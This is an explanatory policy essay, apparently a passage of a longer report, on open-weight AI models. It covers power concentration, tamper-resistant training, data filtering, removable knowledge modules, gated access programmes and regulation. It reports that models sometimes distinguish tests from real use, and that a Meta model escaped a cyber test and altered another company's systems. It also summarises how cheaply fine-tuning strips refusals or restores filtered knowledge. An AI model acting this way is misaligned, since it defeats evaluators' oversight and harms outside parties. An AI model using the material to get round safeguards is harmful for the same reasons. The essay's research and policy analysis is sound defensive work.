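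| Task | Civic group | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Check one draft law, which takes one copy an hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Search a million programs for flaws, at an hour each | 1,000 hours, or about six weeks | 1 hour |
| Watch people continuously, with one copy per person | 1,000 people | 1 million people |
| Finish a project needing a million days of work that copies can share, plus ten days of steps in sequence | 1,010 days | 11 days |

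The groups are equal only at the first task, which needs a single copy. On the last task, the government's advantage falls from 1,000-fold to about 92-fold, because extra copies can't speed up steps that must be done in sequence. In reality, experiments, factories and human decisions would add more such steps, so a thousand times the compute would rarely bring a thousand times the results. But even a tenfold gap could decide a contest in which one side attacks first.

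Now suppose the civic group has to wait six months for an open model as good as the government's. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the best models were improving as if the compute used to train them grew more than thirtyfold a year. At that rate, a model six months behind is like one trained with about a fifth of the compute (√30 ≈ 5.5). This is a serious handicap, but probably a smaller one than the shortage of chips.

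The lag of open-weight models would matter much more if AI sped up its own development. If research moved ten times as fast, six months would contain five years of progress at the old rate. OpenAI released GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, only about four years before GPT-4. In a toy example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, two economies follow the same accelerating curve, e raised to the power t², but one is a single unit of time ahead. That head start alone makes the leader e²ᵗ⁺¹ times as large as the follower, or 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2. Growth may never accelerate like this, but if it did, open weights that arrived a few months late would offer little protection.

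The real delay could also be longer than published estimates of the capability lag, because these generally compare open models with closed models that developers have already released. If a company used a new model internally for three months before launching it, and an open model matched it five months after launch, insiders would have had an eight-month lead.

Decentralizers can reply that a thousand civic groups with 100 chips each would together have as many chips as the government, though unlike the government they would need to agree on a plan. Open weights could do more by reaching organizations that already have large data centres, such as a rival company, a regional government or an allied state. Any of these could run the model on a scale closer to the government's, so publishing it could prevent a monopoly even if most citizens never used it. Public compute would extend this protection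 if the people who might abuse power did not also control the machines.

### What open weights could and couldn't stop

Open weights therefore help most against exclusive access, provided that developers publish models near the frontier and someone independent has the computers to run them. They help somewhat against secret loyalties, because outside researchers can examine a published model for hidden behaviour. But those researchers might miss a carefully hidden loyalty, and they would learn little about a different version that an army kept for its own use.

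Open weights do almost nothing to stop a leader from using AI that is openly loyal to them. A president who has replaced soldiers with obedient drones still controls the drones even if citizens can download the software. Open weights could make the replacement easier, since the president's staff could fine-tune a downloaded model to remove its refusals without asking any company.

Openness more reliably protects people's ability to work in private and to keep using a model after a company withdraws it or a government cuts off access. An opposition newspaper with its own copy could still translate documents and check figures during a crackdown, as long as it had electricity and a working computer. Such uses need only a few copies of a reasonably good model, so they would still be worth something despite the thousandfold gap and the lag. They might make it harder to prepare a takeover unnoticed,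 but they wouldn't stop one already under way.

### Other checks on concentrated power

MacAskill and Moorhouse would spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, and keep frontier AI available to many parties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could control an entire army through AI with secret loyalties. Both measures would make it harder for one person to command everything. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought out a drawback, which is that a government with several suppliers can more easily replace one that refuses an improper request. Using several suppliers protects a state from them, but other officials, such as judges or legislators, would need to share control over how the state uses the systems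 in order to protect its citizens from abuse.

Outside auditors with access inside a company could look for problems that neither customers nor legislators can see. They could examine training records, test unreleased models and find out who can change a model's instructions. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

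The audits could help against executives who misuse their own models, if the auditors look for misuse as well as technical failures. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, so the auditors will have some reason not to offend them. Auditing the companies also does little to restrain the president whose administration set the deadline. To check both executives and the president, auditors would need a protected right to report to Congress or a court.

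Legal limits on military and police use address open loyalty more directly. A law could reserve certain decisions for people, such as whether to use force against a crowd, and could cap how much of the military or police any one official commands through AI. It could also require military systems to refuse clearly illegal orders, which would restore the check that soldiers provided in 1991. The systems would need protection from tampering, because anyone able to fine-tune them could remove these refusals. A contract with a supplier is a weaker safeguard than a law, since a government can switch to a supplier with looser terms.

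Laws could also govern the power to restrict access. The Center for American Progress thinks a president may sometimes need to block a dangerous model, but only temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic, which had just been subject to such an order, also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set by statute. These checks would have to work quickly. The June order lasted only 18 days, so a court ruling that took a month would have come too late.

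The law could also require companies to disclose what their unreleased models can do, how much compute they use to run them and who has access. This would make it harder for a small group to gain a large lead in secret, without giving attackers any weights. The details could still help rivals or foreign governments, so some might have to go only to a legislative committee or to several independent agencies. The same requirement would have to cover models that governments build or use in secret, because a president or general could exploit exclusive access as easily as a chief executive could. However, a democratic government can't impose disclosure on an authoritarian rival, so it would have to rely on intelligence services and limits on chips to counter the secret foreign model that Amodei fears.

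## Can released weights keep their safeguards, and can access be widened without release?

A developer with a dangerous model has options between publishing it and locking it away. It could try to build safeguards into the weights that users can't remove, or take out the dangerous knowledge and publish the rest. It could also let more people use the full model on its own servers, or delay publication until defenders have prepared. So far, though, no built-in safeguard has been strong enough to stop a determined attacker with suitable training data and a small budget.

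### Training a model to resist alteration

People routinely remove the trained refusals from downloaded models. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards harder to remove. In one version, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model to give harmful answers, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. Another approach, unlearning, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model or scramble the internal signals that carry it.

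The inventors of these methods often report that a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack such models. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that attackers could reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

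In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. They scored each altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 meant fully compliant, specific and convincing. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost most of its ability is not very dangerous. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

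The most effective of the five defences lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the defended model answered only about 18% of the general test correctly, compared with 45% for the original. Another defence left general ability intact but gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks. A few early tests on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters suggested that larger models are just as easy to alter.

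Such training may still stop people from weakening a model's refusals by accident, which can happen even when they fine-tune on harmless data. Hossain and colleagues tried a mild attack in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. One defence cut the resulting score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Such a defence might help a company whose customer-service records contain some abusive messages, but a criminal would use a stronger attack.

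### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusals are easy to undo because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. An attacker would have to teach that knowledge to a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 6.9-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter first searched every document for terms common in papers on biological threats. It kept the documents with fewer than two such terms, which were more than 90% of the total. The strictest version discarded all the others. In a gentler version, a small AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

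The researchers then tested the models on fairly harmless facts related to biological weapons. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

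The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the best alternatives withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid one leading unlearning method.

Overcoming this obstacle still costs little. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put one such attack at about ten hours on a single advanced chip, or $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing, because the test they used and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000 to make. But if the first attacker shared the retrained model,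 others could download it without paying for that material.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish these models' weights. When the researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data, growing from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered models' predictions about viral mutations only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models' predictions. For other proteins, the figure was 99%. The filter was therefore quite selective, and its effect grew with model size.

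Further training on viral proteins restored nearly all the lost ability, at a cost of at most $79 for the largest model. The original training took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, so the further training needed less than 0.5% as much computing. The cost rose with model size and might become a real obstacle for much larger models. But most of the relevant protein data is public, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest that governments or developers may also need to control access to the data or the models.

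### What filtering cannot remove

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. Models trained on filtered data answered well. Adding a form of unlearning made them fail, as intended, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

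How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can look up the right paper may not need the model's help. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search for answers better than novices, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with web access would still be less useful to an attacker than a model with knowledge of the subject. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test in large models.

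Filtering also removes knowledge that people need for good purposes. When O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their models had lost useful ability, they left out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap too much with the material they wanted to remove. Their reassuring result therefore applies to a lawyer or an engineer, but not to someone developing a vaccine.

Attacking and defending software often take the same skill, because people have to recognize a flaw before they can exploit or repair it. This is probably why Moonshot's removal of hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data had only a small effect.

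Filtering training data also doesn't work well for preventing tendencies, as opposed to removing knowledge. Models trained without toxic text are not reliably harder to turn toxic, perhaps because toxicity doesn't depend on a few specialized documents. Filtering out facts about pathogens would likewise do little to prevent misalignment, because a model can pursue the wrong goal without knowing those facts.

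### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable module

With filtering, a developer would have to train two models to offer one version to vaccine researchers and another to the public. At the frontier, that could cost billions of dollars more. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from a single training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio.

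Their method, called GRAM, adds small groups of extra weights, called modules, to every layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. General text trains the main weights as usual. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both the main weights and the virology module, but training always updates the module and only sometimes updates the main weights. Knowledge specific to virology therefore collects mostly in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for approved users. With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run gives 16 versions of the model.

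Roland and colleagues tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and performance on general text hardly changed. Producing the five versions they compared by filtering would have taken five times as much computing. The results were similar in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as models grew.

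The modules worked better than filtering when some labels were missing. With only half of the training documents labelled by subject, deleting a module left the model as good at predicting text in that subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%, because unlabelled virology papers stayed in the training data. Even the 60% figure is high partly because much of predicting a scientific paper is predicting ordinary English.

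Roland and colleagues found that GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but each of their attacks used only about half a million tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many. The results therefore don't suggest that deleting a module would stop an attacker who could overcome filtering. Roland and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text, not what the models could help someone do, and did not know whether later training in following instructions would spread the hazardous knowledge back into the main weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports that a related method kept such knowledge in removable parts during that training.

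In July 2026, Amodei suggested on Anthropic's website that modular training might make open-weight models safer. But Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used the method in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Even if the method works, the developer and its approved users will have a more complete model than everyone else, which is the imbalance Howard objected to in 2023.

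### Wider access without published weights

Some developers let more people use a dangerous ability without publishing the weights. In a staged release, the developer begins with a small group of users, watches for unexpected problems, and gradually widens access. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months.

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws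 and that about 150 organizations would join them.

OpenAI's Daybreak, which launched in May, is open to a wider range of users. Under its trusted access system, individuals can verify their identity and companies can request access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. At launch, OpenAI offered verified defenders a version of GPT-5.5 for work such as analysing malicious software, and reserved the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized attack testing, with stricter checks on users. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that the programme removes many of the filters that block security work for ordinary customers. Daybreak has also let approved security companies build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products from the start, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak'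 security project and reveals new cyber model*. OpenAI expanded this part of the programme in August, as its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the users? | What can they inspect? | What power does the developer keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer, until it publishes | The model's answers at first, and the weights at the end | It can delay or cancel, but only before publication |
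| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | The model's answers, including flaws it finds in their software | It can change the model or withdraw access |
| Daybreak | OpenAI, with security companies also serving their own customers | The model's answers, with fewer filters for approved users | It can set tiers, control accounts and withdraw access |
| Deep research access | Usually the developer, unless a law gives a public body the choice | Potentially the weights, internal workings and training records, on secure machines | It keeps the weights and may restrict what researchers publish |

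These programmes spread the use of a capability more than they spread power. Ten of Glasswing's 11 outside launch partners are large companies. Including them makes sense because they maintain software that billions of people use, but it also gives them a tool that smaller competitors lack. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports a wider effort by OpenAI, which promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support over six months, with priority for defenders who have few resources. These defenders would still need OpenAI's permission, and in 2026 the US government also gained influence over who could use such models.

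Outside researchers often need more than a model's answers. They may have to examine its weights or fine-tune a copy to look for a hidden loyalty or test whether a safeguard is superficial. The developer could allow this on machines it controls, so that no one takes the weights away. Government testers already get part of this access when developers switch off a model's outer safeguards for them. But if the developer chooses the researchers and can veto their findings, the public still has to trust the company being checked.

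Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggest that developers might give some weights only to verified users with approved purposes, much as hospitals restrict access to medical databases. A hospital could then run a powerful model privately. But any recipient could leak the weights, as someone did with Meta's first LLaMA model.

Technical locks might reduce that danger. Casper and colleagues describe splitting a model so that some layers run on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. This slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers if there are only a few. Another option ties the model to certified chips, which many small organizations couldn't afford. A third encrypts the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current tools can do this only for models with tens of millions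 of parameters, and Muse Spark Open has 816 billion.

### Using the delay before open models catch up

Open-weight models already lag the leading models in hacking ability by four to seven months. Helen Toner, a CSET researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay that governments should use such delays. Only a few rich developers can build a new capability at first, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner thought that stopping its spread for good would require ever more intrusive control over computing and research. She called the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare.

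The buffer is useful only if defenders finish the necessary work before it ends. In software, they must find a flaw, write and test a repair, and get people to install it. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software in January, the supplier issues a repair in March, and the last hospital installs it in September. If an equally capable open model appears in June, some hospitals are exposed for up to three months. Attackers can also study the repair to learn where the flaw was, which can increase the risk to hospitals that haven't installed it.

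AI has made the first step, finding flaws, much faster than the others. Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners found their 10,000 flaws in about eight weeks, an average of 200 each, but that count doesn't show how many were repaired. Small suppliers and volunteers who maintain free software may need money and staff more than another list of problems. Early access to a model also does little for equipment that nobody maintains, which its owners may have to replace or disconnect from the internet.

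Biology needs a longer buffer, because a few months' warning would not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Governments can take other measures sooner, such as requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which Özcan and colleagues recommend, but a new law also takes time to pass and enforce. Governments would therefore have to start when tests suggest that a dangerous ability is coming, before a model has it.

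Outside defenders can use this buffer only if someone tells them about the new model. Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes and specialist agencies to share intelligence in both directions, so that experts on pathogens or power grids can shape the tests and learn the results early. If a developer uses a new model internally for three months without warning anyone, outside defenders lose three months of the buffer.

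An open-weight developer could lengthen the buffer by delaying publication. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching the model. A developer could instead wait six months, give software maintainers and hospitals gated access during that time, and publish the weights once they had made the most important repairs. But if a competitor published a similar model after one month, the other five months would achieve very little. Several developers, including those in China, would have to delay together.

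A longer buffer also has a drawback for decentralizers, because the companies and officials with early access keep their exclusive advantage for longer. How serious this is depends partly on who gets early access. Any one company or government would find it harder to dominate a thousand independent organizations working with a model from the first month than a dozen large partners, and the larger group would probably complete more of the repairs.

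## What rules have been proposed for powerful open weights, and whom do they favour?

If only one open-weight developer delays publication, it may lose users to a competitor that doesn't. Governments and researchers have therefore proposed rules that would bind many developers. Critics reply that safety rules mostly protect the leading companies. Some of the proposals would do that, including one or two that formally treat every developer alike.

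### Releasing models by tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would stay free to download. If a frontier model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Other people could experiment with it in a sandbox, without holding its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world would then go without them.

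A developer would justify release with what the UK's AI Security Institute calls a safety case. This consists of a precise claim, for example that the model would not help a novice produce a pathogen, together with evidence and an explanation of how the evidence supports the claim. Government safety institutes would set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. In 2025 each company still decided for itself. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure whether a model can help people make such weapons, but no common standard required DeepSeek to find out whether R1 could.

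Tiers mainly address misuse, and a developer could avoid them by publishing from a country that hadn't adopted the standard. Vetting researchers and running sandboxes takes staff and machines, which Meta can pay for more easily than a university. Unless a public body ran the sandboxes, tiers would favour large open developers over small ones.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in more detail, in six stages. The Chinese safety organization Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which itself publishes open-weight models.

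1. **Identify the risks.** The developer considers misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they know of no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.
2. **Set thresholds.** Three factors determine how much danger a release creates: where people will use the model, who might attack with it, and what it could do after hostile fine-tuning. A fourth, society's resilience, determines how much danger is tolerable.
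3. **Analyse the model.** Testers try to strip its safeguards, auditors get full access to the weights, and the developer compares the results with what existing tools can do.
4. **Evaluate the risk.** The developer puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. **Reduce the risk.** Most of this work has to happen before publication, for example by filtering the training data.
6. **Govern the release.** Hosting sites and companies that adapt the model need their own checks, because the developer's checks don't travel with the weights.

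| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable even if others remove the safeguards | Publishes the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or offers an API while it decides |
| Red | Crosses a line set in advance | Suspends or postpones release |

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a careful release. Z.ai gave the model to vetted security partners first, then widened API access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Anthropic nevertheless warned in late September that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic is a competitor, so its warning isn't neutral either, but the disagreement exposes a weakness in the framework, which lets developers choose the zone for their own models and sets no penalty for choosing one that is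 too lenient.

The amount of scrutiny also depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A release that surpassed them would need an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. A developer that always stayed well behind could therefore qualify for light checks every time, even as its models became more dangerous in absolute terms. Tse and colleagues anticipate this and ask developers to review periodically whether small increases have added up. The light checks still spare universities and start-ups most of the cost.

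China may also adopt tiered rules. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Chinese policy is moving towards free release of basic capabilities, security review of frontier ones, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. The last tier would keep some models from foreign attackers, but Chinese companies and state agencies would still have them. Foreign customers who use Chinese open models as leverage with American laboratories would lose access to the best ones.

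### Testing open and closed models alike

The mandatory tests that Amodei proposed in July on Anthropic's behalf would address misuse and misalignment directly by checking models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. But developers could avoid the tests by moving abroad or by publishing a half-trained model for others to finish. Tse and colleagues also note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes passing a test less informative.

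Mike Masnick, on his technology blog Techdirt (2026), accuses Amodei of wanting to "ban all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". He accepts that there are legitimate reasons for safety tests, but fears that once the law requires them, they will become expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can manage, again leaving customers with only a few suppliers. David Sacks and other critics make a similar charge of regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

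The exemption answers part of this objection, because it would protect a university's language model or a start-up's medical assistant. But it wouldn't protect Moonshot, Meta or Reflection, whose strongest models put the most pressure on the closed laboratories. Much would depend on how the law defined "sufficiently capable". A fixed limit on training compute would cover more small developers each year as training became cheaper. A limit that rose with the frontier would avoid this, but it would also exempt models with abilities that had worried testers the year before.

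Tests can be cheap to run. At the prices AISI reported in July, ten attempts on its simulated company network with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460. Biological experts, laboratory trials and lawyers cost far more, and delays may too. If every new model had to wait 30 days for review, for example, Google could sell other products in the meantime, but a start-up with one model might have nothing else to sell.

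Closed laboratories get a bigger advantage from the standard for passing a safety test. Suppose two companies build equally capable models, either of which could help someone make a pathogen if it had no safeguards. The closed developer passes by showing testers that its filters block such requests, while the open developer fails because it has to assume that someone will remove its model's refusals. The same rule therefore lets only the closed developer sell that capability. This could be the right result if the danger is real, but it is also the commercial advantage that critics complain about. The advantage would shrink if open developers found a reliable way to leave dangerous knowledge out of their weights.

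National tests would do little to control a model published abroad. Amodei thinks China might cooperate at least against AI-enabled biological weapons, since it has the same interest in preventing them. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the US president had turned down such cooperation despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping.

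### Washington's tests for closed models only

In August, the White House took nearly the opposite approach to Amodei's. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that its voluntary framework covers only models that are closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. Companies can give the government such a model up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that officials hadn't clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", and that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. A small company may have to guess whether its next model is covered if it lacks the lobbyists a large company can ask.

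The exclusion of open models may not last. Officials told AI companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open models, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency's summary of American reports, adds that open models might face review if their abilities improved sharply. But a voluntary framework would be a poor way to regulate Moonshot or Alibaba. It depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", a source told Axios, and Chinese developers have little reason to want that.

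*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) uses Meta to illustrate the problem. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's error and altered another company's systems. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that it makes no sense to exempt the newer model from review because its weights would be public. The exclusion also gives developers a small incentive to choose the less reversible form of release, since publishing the weights takes a model outside the framework.

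Reviewers of an open model can remove its safeguards themselves and test what is left, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. Some people think reviewing open models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards, and testing without the safeguards answers this objection better than MacCarthy does. MacCarthy replies that users can also defeat safeguards on closed models, which is true but ignores the closed developer's ability to respond.

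### The European Union's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act has the most developed binding rules for open models. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, with information about the model's design and use, must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary but is exempt from the other two duties.

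The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of open models above that threshold have the same main duties as developers of closed ones, which Tse and colleagues list as evaluating the model, testing it against attacks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. Apertus, at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, is below the threshold, while GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, is above it. A model that uses 42 billion parameters at a time, as Muse Spark Open does, would cross it after training on about 40 trillion tokens.

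The exemption also depends on the licence. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a licence does not qualify as free and open-source if it restricts large users or makes some of them buy a separate commercial licence. Moonshot's $20 million revenue clause would therefore probably disqualify Kimi K3 from the exemption, however much compute its training used. The exemption requires a stricter kind of openness than most leading open-weight developers practise.

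The European rules favour closed laboratories less than Amodei's tests do. They don't automatically forbid an open release above the line, though a developer still has to reduce the risks it finds. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply, and Özcan and colleagues note that for open models it emphasizes safeguards before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's market access and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

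The rules are weakest against people who alter a model after release. Someone who substantially changes a model can legally become its provider, and the Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of a third of the original training compute. Stripping safeguards or restoring filtered knowledge takes far less, under 0.5% in the protein-model experiments of Maiwald and colleagues. Most such changes therefore do not trigger a provider's duties, which a criminal would ignore anyway. A foreign developer with no European business can also publish its weights elsewhere for Europeans to download.

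### What a ban could still reach

MacCarthy wants governments to ban models that fail their tests, and thinks a ban could work. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or use them on a cloud run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. A ban would push the models onto hidden websites, where ordinary companies wouldn't go. He compares the ban to gun control, which reduces harm even though some criminals still get guns.

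Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies*, published in *Lawfare*, what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Part of the answer may depend on file size. Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 35 hours to download over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, so someone could get a copy from a foreign site over a weekend. Running it is much harder, because most people would have to rent machines from a host. A ban could therefore limit the use of very large models more than their possession, and it would have the least effect on models small enough to run on a laptop.

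Export controls would depend on what Khawam, in the other *Lawfare* analysis, calls the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint before publication is the developer, which can still withhold the weights. After publication, controls could target hosts, cloud companies and chip suppliers. US export rules have so far not covered published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that a January 2025 rule put certain closed weights under export control but excluded any that the developer had released publicly. The Commerce Department is not enforcing even the controls on closed weights, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

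An essay on Just Security points out that extending such controls to open models would require developers to check who was downloading, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. A licence requirement might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections regardless. The Supreme Court imposed such protections on film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), requiring censors to go to court quickly and prove their case rather than leaving the film-maker to sue. A similar rule for weights would make it harder for officials to block a release for political reasons.

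A ban on models that failed a test would favour closed laboratories for the reason given above. A ban on Chinese models alone would favour all their American rivals, open or closed, and would have little to do with safety. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, uses the slogan "Regulate conduct, not code" and warns that a categorical ban could weaken competition at home, since American start-ups and scientists regularly use these models.

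### American measures against Chinese models

By November 2026 the Trump administration had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies over their open models, but it had used or discussed four narrower measures.

| Measure | Danger it addresses | How people could get round it | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on government purchases | Dependence and leaks inside government | A contractor uses a renamed Chinese model | American suppliers, open and closed |
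| Duty to disclose Chinese models | Dependence among US companies | A company buys a product without asking which model is inside | American suppliers, open and closed |
| Chip controls | A more powerful authoritarian rival | Smuggling, foreign data centres, more efficient training | American laboratories, though Nvidia loses sales |
| Action against distillation | Rivals copying closed models cheaply | Many false accounts, or answers collected from other users | Closed laboratories |

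These rules aim to reduce dependence on China and slow its progress in AI, but none of them would stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model.

Zhou found that Washington relies partly on purchasing limits, which began with individual agencies and states. Texas, for example, barred DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025. Such bans protect official data but leave private companies free to use the same products.

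The disclosure duty would rely on embarrassing companies that use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story of 18 November, describes a plan to make companies list on their websites the Chinese models they use. The plan would cover Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said that it mostly uses American models and that it runs the Chinese ones only through approved US providers, which keep the data separate. Customers wouldn't learn of that precaution from a list of models. In November it was unclear whether the plan had much support.

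Chip controls affect open weights indirectly, by making the next strong Chinese model harder to train. The controls began with chips, and since 2022 the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment too. More recently the controls have expanded to remote use of cloud computers, as American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* explains. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but they didn't stop DeepSeek, because developers can also improve their models with better algorithms.

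Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders think their country is about two years behind because of its lack of compute. That is much longer than the lag AISI measured in hacking. Amodei would attribute part of the difference to distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. Another essay on Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. The extra time would still help defenders who have software to repair.

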